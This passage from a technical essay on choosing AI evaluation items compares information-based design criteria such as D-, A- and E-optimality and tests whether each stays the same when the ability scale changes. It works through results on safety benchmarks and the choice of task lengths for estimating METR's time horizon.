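A derivation in *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design* (Tarek, 2026) helps to explain what total information assumes. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to quantify how far data are expected to move an analyst's beliefs. The divergence depends on the order in which the distributions are compared. With many observations, one order leads to the log determinant of the information matrix. The other leads to the trace of that matrix, weighted by the prior covariance, which for one ability is the prior variance. Summing information without weights thus corresponds to assuming the same prior variance for every model on the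 chosen scale. If those variances were equal on e^θ, the evaluator would already know θ about seven times as precisely for a model at θ = 2 as for one at θ = 0.

Waite gives two examples of the log criterion's invariance. The first is a model of exponential decay, which an analyst can describe by the decay rate or by its reciprocal, the lifetime. Switching between them changes the log information for every design by the same amount, four times the logarithm of the lifetime. The second is a logistic regression with one input, whose curve has the same form as that of a 2PL item. The same designs are optimal whether the analyst describes the curve by its intercept and slope or by its midpoint and slope.

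These results require the averages to be finite. Waite shows that if every lifetime between zero and some upper limit is equally likely, the average for the decay model is minus infinity for every design, so the criterion cannot be used to choose one. For a 2PL item, log information falls roughly in proportion to the distance between ability and difficulty, so its average is finite when abilities follow a normal distribution but not when they follow a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. A finite cohort always gives a finite sum, but one extreme model can still have too much influence. If the only items have a = 2 and b = 2, each provides information of about 0.0002 for a model at θ = 7. Without earlier answers, doubling that amount raises the criterion as much as doubling the information about any other model. Counting some initial information for every model prevents this.

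The distribution of abilities must also stay the same when the scale changes. *D-optimal Designs for Multinomial Logistic Models* (2017) notes that a prior on one set of parameters induces a prior on any one-to-one relabelling of them. Two evaluators will agree if they use the induced distribution, but may disagree if each assumes a uniform distribution on their own scale. For example, a uniform distribution of θ between 0 and 2 puts half of the models below θ = 1, while a uniform distribution of e^θ over the corresponding range puts only 27% there.

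### A criterion that needs no cohort

Firth and Hinde (1997), in *Parameter neutral optimum design for non-linear models*, looked for an invariant criterion that would not require a detailed prior. Their criterion is not the sum of logarithms. Burghaus and Dette (2013), in *Optimal designs for nonlinear regression models with respect to non-informative priors*, attribute to them and to an earlier author the integral, over the parameters, of the square root of the determinant of the information matrix. For one ability, the evaluator maximises

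∫ √I(θ) dθ.

Since 1/√I is the approximate standard error, the integral measures the length of the ability range in standard errors. This gives a rough idea of how many levels of ability the suite can distinguish. Relabelling the scale multiplies √I by dθ/dφ and each small step by dφ/dθ. The two factors cancel, so the integral doesn't change.

Burghaus and Dette derive the formula from the usual calculation of expected information, using the Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to the square root of the determinant. This prior changes with the suite, which would be odd if it described beliefs about a cohort. Firth and Hinde prove that their criterion is equivalent to G-optimality under a Jeffreys prior. G-optimality minimises the largest variance among the model's predicted responses. Firth and Hinde apply their methods to exponential decay and to quantal response models, where each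 observation is a yes or no, as with a test item.

For a single 2PL item, the integral equals the change in 2·arcsin(√P) over the range. Between θ = 0 and θ = 2, item A alone scores 1.30 and item B alone 1.17. Over the whole ability scale, every item on its own scores π, whatever its difficulty and discrimination. An item with low discrimination provides little information at any one ability but spreads it over a wide range. Two identical items score 4.44 over the whole scale, while two items with very different difficulties score close to 6.28, so the criterion favours items with widely spread difficulties. In practice an evaluator would have to limit the range, for instance to the abilities between those of two named models, which both evaluators can find on their own scales.

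For models with several parameters, Firth and Hinde (1997) found in *On bayesian D-optimum design criteria and the equivalence theorem in non-linear models* that some Bayesian versions of D-optimality are not concave, depending on the prior. The standard test for whether a design is the best possible may then fail, although a local version still works. This problem does not arise with one ability, because the square root is concave and so the integral above is too.

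### Evidence from six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues tested their two rules, and a variant of Marginal Fisher that takes items in turn from each quarter of the difficulty range, on six safety benchmarks. In each random split, they held out ten models and used the rest to fit the item parameters and build the suites. They judged the suites by what they call agreement, which is the rank correlation across the ten held-out models between the result on the chosen items and the safety score on the full benchmark. They averaged agreement over 70 to 100 splits.

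The next table gives the agreement at the smallest size they tried where the adaptive test reached 0.90. On SafetyBench, it still hadn't reached 0.90 when they stopped at about 3,000 items. Their simplified version of DISCO selects the items on which the training models split most evenly between safe and unsafe answers. The last column gives the agreement for random items scored by the share of safe answers.

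| Benchmark | Items | Adaptive | Marginal Fisher | Marginal, by difficulty | Total Fisher | DISCO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
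| SimpleSafety | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86* | 0.86 |

The figure with an asterisk is for Anchor Point, a related method that picks representative items from clusters of similar ones. DISCO's own figure on WMDP is 0.81.

Total Fisher was the weakest of the rules based on information. On Anthropic Red Team it did worse than random items, both at 51 items and at 260 (0.87 against 0.96). This is probably because it scores each item separately, so it keeps adding items that suit the same group of models even after the suite has measured that group well. Marginal Fisher scores such items lower as the suite measures the group better.

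Careful selection did not always beat random selection. On HarmBench, random items did as well as any of the information-based rules. On SafetyBench, random items reached 0.90 with about 556 items, fewer than any other method needed, although at 19 items the information-based methods were well ahead (about 0.71 against 0.46). On WMDP, random items slightly outperformed both Total Fisher and Marginal Fisher at 78 items. DISCO matched the adaptive test on Anthropic Red Team and beat Marginal Fisher on three of the six benchmarks. It chooses items using only the shares of safe and unsafe answers, so its choice cannot depend on the ability scale.

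Spagliardi and colleagues used one ability scale throughout, so their results compare selection rules but do not test whether the scale matters. Moving a given set of ability estimates to another scale that preserves their order would not change the agreement, which depends only on ranks, but it could change which items the rules select. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models have safety scores above 0.95, and their abilities range from 1.19 to 6.06. If ability were expressed as σ(θ), summed error would give the weakest of these 67 models about 77 times the weight of the strongest, while total information would give the strongest about 5,900 times the weight of the weakest. The selected items could well differ as a result, and an evaluator with the fitted parameters could check by running both rules again on σ(θ).

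### Dividing the ability range into bins

An evaluator can also divide the ability range into bins and choose informative items for each, instead of adding up precision over models. This approach is associated with metabench, a compressed collection of benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) describes metabench as using Fisher information to select items. Binning guarantees that some items are chosen for every part of the range, including parts with few models.

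Within a bin, the choice of items does not depend on the scale if the evaluator compares items at a single ability, for the same reason as in a test of one model. However, the boundaries of equal-width bins do depend on the scale. If two bins cover the range from θ = 0 to θ = 4, they meet at θ = 2 when their widths are equal on θ, but at about θ = 3.3 when their widths are equal on e^θ. Bins that contain equal numbers of models avoid this, because relabelling preserves the models' order. The midpoint of a bin also moves with the scale, so the evaluator should compare items at the ability of a particular model in the bin, such as the median one.

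Sorting items by difficulty, as in the variant of Marginal Fisher, is also invariant to reparameterisation if difficulty means the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. If items are sorted by the ability at which their information peaks, their order can change, because reparameterisation can move the peaks of items with different discriminations by different amounts.

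## Several abilities: what a change of units or axes does to each criterion

With several abilities, relabelling turns an information matrix M into JᵀMJ. For a given system, J is the same for every item, like the factor c in the one-ability case, but it can raise some entries of M and lower others. Whether the two evaluators choose the same items therefore depends on their criterion.

### The determinant

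D-optimality always gives the same choice. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, and J and Jᵀ have the same determinant, so

det(JᵀMJ) = det(J)²·det(M).

The factor det(J)² is positive and the same for every suite, so the suite with the largest determinant on one scale also has the largest on the other. Sagnol gives a version of this proof for linear changes of scale, such as new units or new axes. The proof also covers nonlinear changes if the evaluator calculates information at a single point, since J is then one fixed matrix. For a suite that many systems will take, choosing the largest sum of log det(M) over the systems gives the same suite on both scales, for the same reason as choosing the largest sum of log information does with one ability.

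Adaptive tests use a shorter form of the criterion. If M is the information so far and the next item adds g·aaᵀ, then

det(M + g·aaᵀ) = det(M)·(1 + g·aᵀM⁻¹a),

so the best next item is the one with the largest g·aᵀM⁻¹a. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of how to test an LLM agent that keeps changing, includes an adaptive test with this rule. The formula also shows why units do not matter. The quantity aᵀM⁻¹a is the approximate variance of the estimate of a·θ, which determines the log-odds that the system passes the item. Two evaluators may label the abilities differently, but they agree on those log-odds and on how uncertain they are.

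The rule needs M to have an inverse, which it lacks at the start of a test. Evaluators can begin with a few fixed items or with some prior information, but they must convert the prior information when the scale changes, as with one ability. Suppose the prior information is 1 for each of two abilities, and two candidate items have discriminations (1, 0) and (0, 1.1) and an even chance of a pass. The rule selects the second item. Doubling all values of the second ability halves the second item's discrimination to 0.55, and an evaluator who again assumes prior information of 1 for each ability would pick the first item. Converting the prior information on the second ability to 1/4 restores the original choice.

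The determinant is essentially the only criterion whose ranking of suites never depends on the units or axes, at least among criteria that apply one fixed formula to the information matrix. For example, suppose two suites have diagonal information matrices. The first has information 1 about each of two abilities, and the second has 4 about the first ability and 1/4 about the second, so both determinants are 1. If we redefine the first ability as θ₂/2 and the second as 2θ₁, the first suite has information 4 and 1/4, and the second has 1 and 1. The suites have swapped matrices, so any formula that ranked one above the other would now reverse its ranking. An invariant criterion must therefore rate them as equal. A similar swap exists for any two suites with equal determinants, and with more than two abilities the argument works by changing two at a time.

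The drawback of D-optimality is that it cannot give one ability more weight than another. If the estimates are uncorrelated, halving the variance of one counts exactly as much as halving the variance of another. An evaluator who cares more about errors in coding than in reading has to use a different criterion, and the choice of items then depends on the scale used for each ability.

### Rotations, units and oblique axes

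Rotating the axes does not change the choice under the other three criteria. A rotation matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = 1 (the identity matrix), so QᵀMQ has the same eigenvalues as M. The trace of M is the sum of the eigenvalues, the trace of M⁻¹ is the sum of their reciprocals, and E-optimality uses the smallest eigenvalue, so none of the three changes. The choice also stays the same under reflections and when every ability is given the same new unit, which multiplies each criterion by a constant.

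One example is the switch from coding and reading ability to their sum and difference. The new axes are perpendicular and both units change by the same factor, √2, so two evaluators who use these different descriptions will agree under all four criteria.

They may disagree if the units change by different factors or if the new axes are oblique, that is, not perpendicular on the old scale. For A-optimality and the trace-of-information criterion, the effect of any change of scale is

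tr((JᵀMJ)⁻¹) = tr(W·M⁻¹) and tr(JᵀMJ) = tr(W⁻¹·M), where W = (JJᵀ)⁻¹.

An evaluator who applies A-optimality on the new scale is therefore minimising a weighted sum of variances and covariances on the old one, with weights given by W. Doubling the numbers on the second ability gives its variance a weight of 4, but gives information about that ability a weight of 1/4 in the trace-of-information criterion. The weights are equal, with no covariance terms, only when J combines a rotation or reflection with the same change of unit for every ability. Any other J reverses the ranking of some pairs of information matrices.

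E-optimality depends on the scale for a related reason. An E-optimal design minimises the largest variance among all weighted sums c·θ whose weights c have length one (Sagnol sets the proof as an exercise). Which weights have length one depends on the units and axes.

### Two items on two scales

Mulder and van der Linden illustrate the criteria with a choice between two items. The two abilities are called coding and reading here. The items so far give an information matrix with rows (3, 2) and (2, 3). The mixed item has discriminations (0.5, 1) and the coding item has (0.8, 0). The system has an even chance of passing either item, so g = 0.25.

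On this scale, D-, A- and E-optimality all select the coding item. The next table adds the trace-of-information criterion and a second scale, which doubles every reading ability value. For A-optimality, the table shows how much each item reduces the sum of the variances, and for the trace, it shows how much information each item adds. Higher is better in every row.

| Criterion | Scale | Mixed item | Coding item | Choice |
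|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: determinant | Original | 5.44 | 5.48 | Coding |
| D: determinant | Reading doubled | 1.36 | 1.37 | Coding |
| A: reduction in variance | Original | 0.039 | 0.076 | Coding |
| A: reduction in variance | Reading doubled | 0.149 | 0.146 | Mixed |
| E: smallest eigenvalue | Original | 1.029 | 1.078 | Coding |
| E: smallest eigenvalue | Reading doubled | 0.3901 | 0.3891 | Mixed |
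| Trace of information added | Original | 0.3125 | 0.16 | Mixed |
| Trace of information added | Reading doubled | 0.125 | 0.16 | Coding |

Only D-optimality gives the same suite whatever the unit for reading ability. A-optimality switches to a different suite when the reading numbers grow by a factor of more than about 1.935, E-optimality at about 1.89 and the trace-of-information criterion at about 1.60. Such factors are realistic because ability is usually measured in standard deviations of some population, and one cohort of models can easily be twice as varied in reading as another.

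A-optimality switches items because doubling the reading scale multiplies the reductions in reading variance by four. Before the new item, each ability has a variance of 0.6, and the errors have a covariance of −0.4 because the earlier items mostly measured the two abilities together. The mixed item reduces the variance for reading by 0.037 and for coding by only 0.002. The coding item reduces the variance for coding by 0.053 and for reading by 0.023. It requires no reading, but knowing one ability better makes it easier to separate the two. The fourfold increase is just enough to put the mixed item ahead. On the original scale, an evaluator who gave the mixed item would get only about half of the possible reduction in total variance.

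The determinant shows the same overlap in another way. With two abilities, a new item raises it by

g·(a₁²M₂₂ + a₂²M₁₁ − 2a₁a₂M₁₂).

The last term lowers the score of an item that combines the abilities in the same way as the earlier items. The mixed item loses 0.5 to this term and adds 0.4375, while the coding item adds 0.48.

Oblique axes can have the same effect as new units. An evaluator might naturally report an overall score, θ₁ + θ₂, together with reading ability, θ₂. A-optimality then selects the mixed item (a reduction of 0.057 against 0.029), as does E-optimality (1.50 against 1.40), while the trace-of-information criterion selects the coding item (0.32 against 0.125). All three criteria made the opposite choice on the original axes. The determinants are still 5.44 and 5.48.

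With a nonlinear scale, the disagreement can depend on which system takes the test. If one evaluator expresses reading as e^θ₂, a small change in θ₂ changes the new number by e^θ₂ times as much. For the same information matrix and items, A-optimality would then select the coding item for a system with reading ability below about 0.66 and the mixed item for a system above that.

### How the trace of information neglects abilities

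The trace-of-information criterion has a second fault, which would remain even if everyone used the same scale. The trace of a sum is the sum of the traces, so a suite's score is

tr(M) = Σ g_j·(a_j1² + a_j2² + …).

Under the trace criterion, an item's score does not depend on the rest of the suite, so an item does not score higher for measuring an ability that the other items do not measure. Krumdick and colleagues explain that they do not simply maximise the trace when selecting items for language models because, with several abilities, this no longer minimises the variance of the estimates.

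Suppose the pool contains five items with discriminations of 1.5 for coding and 0.1 for reading, five with 1.5 and 0.2, and five with 0 and 1.4. Each item has an even chance of a pass, and the budget allows ten items. Items in the third group add the least to the trace, so the trace criterion leaves them out. The standard errors are then 1.3 for coding and 12.6 for reading. Replacing the first group with the third would lower the trace from 5.69 to 5.31 but reduce the standard errors to about 0.60 and 0.64.

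The chosen items differ just enough in their balance of discriminations to make the matrix invertible, but a standard error of 12.6 is useless in practice. An evaluator whose method includes a prior may not notice the problem, because every system would still receive a reading score. That score would mostly reflect the prior.

The criterion does have a theoretical justification. Walker (2016), in *Bayesian information in an experiment and the Fisher information distance*, connected Fisher information with a measure of how much an experiment changes an analyst's beliefs. Prangle, in *High dimensional Bayesian experimental design*, explains the idea by comparison with Shannon information, which uses the difference between the logarithms of the posterior and prior densities. Calculating that difference is expensive, because the posterior density contains a normalising constant, the overall probability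 of the data. Walker's measure uses the slopes of the two logarithms instead. By Bayes' theorem,

log posterior = log prior + log likelihood − log(probability of the data).

By Bayes' rule, the log posterior minus the log prior equals the log likelihood minus the log probability of the data. The last term does not depend on θ, so the slope of the log posterior minus the slope of the log prior is the slope of the log likelihood. The average squared length of this slope over possible data is the trace of the Fisher information matrix. The trace is easy to calculate, but it depends on the units of θ. Shannon information depends on the difference between the log posterior and the log prior, which stays the same because relabelling θ changes both by the same amount.

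*Properties of Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments* (Overstall, 2020) shows that a design can maximise the average trace of the Fisher information without identifying every parameter. The results cover a broad class of statistical models, including those with pass/fail outcomes. In these models, the average trace is a sum of separate scores for the observations, so repeating the single best setting always maximises it. If fewer settings tie for best than there are parameters, no optimal design can identify all the parameters.

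One of Overstall's examples is a logistic regression with four inputs, each between −1 and 1, and five parameters. A numerical search from 1,000 starting points found only two best settings, (−0.87, 1, 1, 1) and its mirror image. Any number of observations at these settings gives only two success rates, which cannot determine five parameters. A design can also have enough settings and still fail to determine the parameters. In a linear model with a constant and a squared term, the optimal settings can all lie at −1 and 1, where the squared term always equals 1, so its effect cannot be separated from the constant.

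An evaluator normally cannot repeat an item, so a suite would not collapse to one or two items as these experiments do. The risk is greatest when the pool contains many similar items with high discrimination, as it may if someone has merged several coding benchmarks with a smaller reading benchmark. The warning is against using the criterion by default. Overstall adds that the result does not matter to an analyst who wants to maximise Walker's measure and will use Bayesian methods afterwards.

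Weighting the trace by a prior covariance matrix, as in Tarek's derivation, would remove the dependence on units if the evaluator converted the matrix along with the scale. The second fault would remain, because the total would still be a sum of separate item scores.

### Letting an adversary choose the scale

Prangle, Harbisher and Gillespie (2019), in *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations*, illustrate both faults with an example. An experimenter divides one unit of time between two counting experiments, spending a share τ on the first. Each experiment gives information about a different parameter, and the first gives it twice as fast. Averaged over the prior, the Fisher information matrix is diagonal, with entries 2τ for the first parameter and 1 − τ for the second.

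The trace is 2τ + (1 − τ), which is largest at τ = 1, so an experimenter who maximises it learns nothing about the second parameter. If the first parameter is measured in units half the size, its values double and its information falls to τ/2. The trace is then largest at τ = 0, and the experimenter learns nothing about the first parameter. If the values are instead multiplied by √2, the trace is the same for every division of the time. The determinant is 2τ(1 − τ) in the original units, and changing the units only multiplies it by a constant, so D-optimality always divides the time equally. Maximising the expected Shannon information gives the same division.

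Prangle and colleagues propose a game to correct the trace-of-information criterion. The experimenter chooses a design, and then an adversary chooses the linear parameterisation in which that design scores lowest. The adversary does this by choosing a matrix A, with θ = Aφ, and the experimenter's score is tr(AᵀMA). The adversary must keep det(A) = 1. Without some such limit, it could push every score towards zero by scaling A down.

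The best response is simple to derive. Let B = AᵀMA, and let p be the number of abilities. Since det(A) = 1, B has the same determinant as M, so its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_p are positive numbers with a fixed product, det(M). The adversary wants to make their sum, the trace of B, as small as possible. The arithmetic mean of positive numbers is at least their geometric mean, so

tr(B) = λ₁ + … + λ_p ≥ p·(λ₁·…·λ_p)^(1/p) = p·det(M)^(1/p).

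The two sides are equal when all the eigenvalues are equal. The adversary can make them equal by choosing A so that AAᵀ = det(M)^(1/p)·M⁻¹, which has determinant 1 as the rules require. An experimenter who expects this response will choose the design that maximises p·det(M)^(1/p), and therefore det(M).

In the two-item example, the information matrix has a trace of 6.31 with the mixed item and 6.16 with the coding item. The adversary can reduce these to 4.66 and 4.68, so the coding item then scores higher. If a suite gives no information about some ability, its determinant is zero and the adversary can push its score arbitrarily close to zero. The game therefore corrects both faults.

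The game is less persuasive as an argument that the determinant is the right criterion, because the result depends on the limit placed on the adversary. Prangle and colleagues call det(A) = 1 a natural restriction, since det(A) appears in the formula for changing the scale of a density. If the adversary instead had to keep the trace of AAᵀ equal to p, the best strategy would be to put almost all the weight on the direction in which M has the least information. The score would approach p times the smallest eigenvalue of M, and the game would lead to E-optimality. The trace limit depends on the original units, however, whereas the limit on det(A) treats all linear scales alike.

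The practical difference can be large. Prangle and colleagues planned 15 blood samples over 24 hours to estimate three parameters of how the body processes a drug. Under the trace-of-information criterion, all 15 samples fell at about hour 12. In a simulated dataset, these samples gave accurate information about a combination of two parameters but left each of the two almost as uncertain as before. The adversarial method put the samples in three clusters, at about 1.1, 3.4 and 14.0 hours, and greatly reduced the uncertainty about both parameters. A method that maximises Shannon information found similar clusters but took at least 36 seconds per design, compared with 1.4 seconds for the adversarial method.

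One criterion averages the information matrix over a prior and then takes the determinant. It is provably invariant to linear changes of scale, and at a single evaluation point it is the same as ordinary D-optimality.

### How much the choice of criterion matters

Mulder and van der Linden compared the criteria in simulated adaptive tests of two abilities. They generated a pool of 200 items with discriminations that averaged 1 for each ability, a wide range of difficulties and some allowance for guessing. Each test began with the same five items, so that the ability estimates could be finite, and then used one of the criteria to select 30 more. The true value of each ability was −1, 0 or 1. They simulated 100 tests for each of the nine combinations, or 900 tests per criterion.

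The table gives the mean squared errors for tests in which both abilities matter. (They also ran tests for a single ability and for a weighted sum, which call for other criteria.)

| Selection rule | Error in first ability | Error in second ability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.911 | 0.868 | 1.779 |
| D-optimality | 0.432 | 0.454 | 0.886 |
| A-optimality | 0.439 | 0.429 | 0.868 |
| E-optimality | 1.273 | 0.892 | 2.165 |

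D- and A-optimality both roughly halved the error compared with random selection. Mulder and van der Linden conclude that A-optimality was slightly more accurate, but the evidence is weak. With 900 tests and roughly normal errors, each average for these two rules has a standard error of about 0.02, and the sums differ by only 0.018.

E-optimality did worse than random selection. Its tests ended with by far the largest variance in the worst-measured direction (3.67, against 0.85 for A-optimality), even though this is the variance E-optimality is meant to minimise. Mulder and van der Linden trace the problem to cases in which a system's abilities are all equally well measured and the errors are uncorrelated. Adding any single item, even one that draws equally on every ability, then leaves the smallest eigenvalue unchanged, because one item can improve the estimate in only one direction. E-optimality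 therefore assigns no value to any item. They also found that for systems with extreme abilities the rule tended to select items of the opposite difficulty. These results are strong evidence against using E-optimality to choose items one at a time, but weaker evidence about using it to compare whole suites.

D-optimality and A-optimality each did better on the quantity they optimise, and neither did much worse on the other's. The sum of the variances at the end of the tests averaged 1.007 for tests chosen by D-optimality and 0.944 for those chosen by A-optimality, a difference of about 7%. Variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of items, so two or three extra items would make up the difference. The determinant of the covariance matrix averaged 0.069 for D and 0.081 for A.

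A's advantage also depends on the scale used to measure it. A-optimality minimises the sum of the variances on the axes it is given, and Mulder and van der Linden's results are detailed enough to recalculate that sum on other axes. The average of the two abilities had a variance of 0.037 in the tests chosen by D and 0.048 in those chosen by A. If an evaluator reported the total of the two abilities together with the second ability, the sum of the variances would be 0.656 for the D tests and 0.667 for the A tests. The actual squared errors are also smaller for the D tests (0.598 against 0.621). An evaluator who wanted A-optimality on those axes would have to rerun the selection on them, and it would select different items.

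The same limitation applies to a recent theoretical result in favour of A-optimality. Lee and Li (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing*, study a rule that minimises a weighted sum of variances, which is ordinary A-optimality when the weights are equal. They show that choosing the best next item each time eventually covers every direction of ability, even though the rule looks only one step ahead. For tests that can reuse items of the same type, they prove that no other combination of selection rule and estimator, within a broad class, has a smaller weighted squared error as the test grows long. That error is in whatever units the evaluator has chosen, so the theorem supports A-optimality equally well on the original scale and on the one with the reading numbers doubled, although the rule selects the coding item on the first and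 the mixed item on the second.

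## A worked case: choosing task lengths to estimate a time horizon

Criteria can disagree even when there is only one ability, if the evaluator must also estimate how sharply a model's success rate falls as tasks get harder. The time horizon, a widely quoted measure of AI progress, is one such case, and a convenient example because its units are hours and minutes.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. AI models then attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a logistic curve fitted to its results gives a 50% chance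 of success. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this length measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model spends on them.

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite that METR (2026) released in January, has 228 tasks. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for just five of those 31. In a later note on modelling choices, METR (2026) reported that no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours and estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

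Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

### Two task lengths and two unknowns

METR's curve gives the probability that a model succeeds at a task of length t as

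P = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is the 2PL formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the model under test and not to the item. Both h and β are unknown, so the information is a 2 × 2 matrix.

The calculation below illustrates which task lengths would be best for estimating them. METR's own procedure is to give each model its whole suite, which takes about 1,000 runs.

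Suppose that h is 10 hours, β is 1, and the evaluator can use N = 100 different tasks, 50 of one length and 50 of another. Suppose also that the two lengths are symmetric, so that the log-odds of success are z on the shorter tasks and −z on the longer ones. The lengths are then 10e^(−z) and 10e^z hours. (For every design in the table below, allowing asymmetric lengths would not improve the result.)

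Each task contributes g·aaᵀ to the information matrix, where g = P(1 − P) as before, and a lists the slopes of the log-odds with respect to h and β:

a = (β/h, ln h − ln t).

With β = 1, this is (1/h, z) for the shorter tasks and (1/h, −z) for the longer ones. The off-diagonal entries cancel when the tasks are added up, so M has rows (Ng/h², 0) and (0, Ngz²). Inverting it gives the approximate variances:

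variance of h = h²/(N·g)

variance of β = 1/(N·g·z²).

Moving the lengths apart lowers g, which worsens the estimate of the horizon. It also raises z, which at first improves the estimate of the slope. The criterion determines how much precision in one estimate to give up for precision in the other.

### What each criterion chooses

The determinant of M is proportional to (g·z)². It is largest at z = 1.5434, a value that Atkinson and Woods derive for any logistic curve with an unknown intercept and slope. This gives success rates of about 82% and 18%, at task lengths of 2.1 and 46.8 hours respectively. An evaluator who described the curve by its intercept and slope, or by the 50% and 80% horizons, would get the same two lengths, because D-optimality is invariant to relabelling.

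A-optimality minimises the sum of the two variances, and the resulting design depends on how the evaluator expresses the horizon. Whichever form is used, the last two columns of the table give the standard errors of the horizon in hours and of the natural-log slope, so that the designs can be compared.

| Criterion | Task lengths (hours) | Success rates | Standard error of h | Standard error of β |
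|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimality, any parameters | 2.1 and 46.8 | 82% and 18% | 2.63 | 0.17 |
| A-optimality, h in hours | 6.4 and 15.6 | 61% and 39% | 2.05 | 0.46 |
| A-optimality, h in minutes | 9.4 and 10.6 | 51% and 49% | 2.00 | 3.47 |
| A-optimality, natural log of h | 2.7 and 36.7 | 79% and 21% | 2.44 | 0.19 |
| A-optimality, log of h to base 2 | 3.9 and 25.6 | 72% and 28% | 2.23 | 0.24 |
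| A-optimality, log of h to base 10 | 1.2 and 87 | 90% and 10% | 3.29 | 0.15 |

The most extreme result comes from recording the horizon as 600 minutes instead of 10 hours, which would lead an evaluator to choose tasks that are almost all the same length. The slope would then have a standard error of about 3.5 when its true value is 1, so the results could not show that longer tasks are harder.

This happens because A-optimality adds a variance in squared hours to a variance that has no unit of time. In hours, task lengths of 6.4 and 15.6 give a variance of 4.20 for the horizon and 0.21 for the slope, a total of 4.41. Lengths of 9.4 and 10.6 give 4.00 and 12.02, a much worse total of 16.02. In minutes, the variance of the horizon is 3,600 times as large and the variance of the slope is unchanged. The totals become about 15,120 and 14,424, so the second pair is now better. Its 5% reduction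 in the variance of the horizon outweighs the loss of nearly all information about the slope.

Taking logarithms removes the dependence on whether length is measured in hours or minutes, since a change of unit only shifts the origin, but it introduces a choice of base. log₂ h is 1.44 times ln h, while the slope per doubling of task length is 0.69 times the slope on the natural-log scale. Base 2 therefore gives more weight to the horizon's variance and less to the slope's, and base 10 does the reverse. By varying the unit or the base, an evaluator could make nearly any symmetric pair between two 10-hour lengths and the pair 0.9 and 110 hours A-optimal.

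All of these descriptions are in common use. METR's notes give horizons in hours in some places and in minutes in others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve with an intercept and a slope in log₂ t. The intercept is the log-odds of success on a task of length 1, which may mean one hour or one minute, so the unit of time matters again even though the formula uses logarithms. With natural logs, the symmetric pair of task lengths that minimises the sum of the intercept and slope variances is 1.6 and 62 hours if the unit is an hour, and 1.1 and 92 hours if it is a minute.

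A more sensible version of A-optimality would add up variances that share a unit, such as those of the 50% and 80% horizons, which are both times. The symmetric pair of task lengths that minimises the sum of these variances is 4.5 and 22.2 hours, whether the evaluator works in hours or minutes. If the evaluator uses the logarithms of both horizons, the pair is 2.8 and 36.3 hours, whatever the base. The choice between these pairs depends on whether an error of one hour matters equally for both horizons or an error of 10% does. In this example the 80% horizon is only 2.5 hours, so measuring errors in hours gives most of the weight to the 50% horizon.

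### Choosing one target

If the evaluator cares only about the 50% horizon, the slope's variance can be ignored. The horizon's variance, h²/(N·g), is smallest when g = 1/4, so all the tasks should be about 10 hours long. Using ln h instead of h divides this variance by h² for every design, so the choice stays the same, as in the case of one ability. The pair of 9.4 and 10.6 hours in the table is close to this design. Switching to minutes had in effect made the 50% horizon the only target, although the evaluator had not decided to do this.

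This design works only if the guess of 10 hours is about right. If the model passes 67 of 100 ten-hour tasks, its horizon is clearly longer than 10 hours, but how much longer depends on the slope β, which we cannot estimate from tasks of a single length. The horizon would be about 20 hours if β = 1 and 33 hours if β = 0.6.

An evaluator could borrow the slope from other models, and there is some evidence for doing so. METR compared several curves by how well they predicted results on held-out families of tasks, and the version with one slope for all models did best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. If the evaluator treats the shared slope as known, only the horizon is left to estimate, and 10-hour tasks are both D-optimal and A-optimal on any scale.

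The choice moves if the target is the 80% horizon. METR calculates it as

h₈₀ = h·(1/4)^(1/β),

which is 2.5 hours here. Among symmetric pairs, the best for this target is 2.3 and 44 hours, with a standard error of about 35% of h₈₀. But for this target symmetry is a costly restriction. Using 100 tasks of 2.5 hours each reduces the standard error to 25%, and about 50 such tasks would match the best symmetric pair. Again, the raw and the log scale lead to the same choice.

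Testing at the target length also makes the result depend less on the shape of the curve. METR found that replacing the logistic curve with reasonable alternatives changed Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by up to a factor of two.

For very high success rates, the formulas lead to a poor design. The 99% horizon in this example is about 6 minutes, but the design with the smallest calculated variance puts about three quarters of the tasks at 0.9 hours and the rest at 110 hours, and estimates the horizon by extrapolation. This would be reasonable if the logistic curve held exactly, but METR reports that models fail very easy tasks more often than the curve predicts. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so the extrapolation would end in the range where the curve fits worst. METR does not report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring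 it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

### What an evaluator could do in practice

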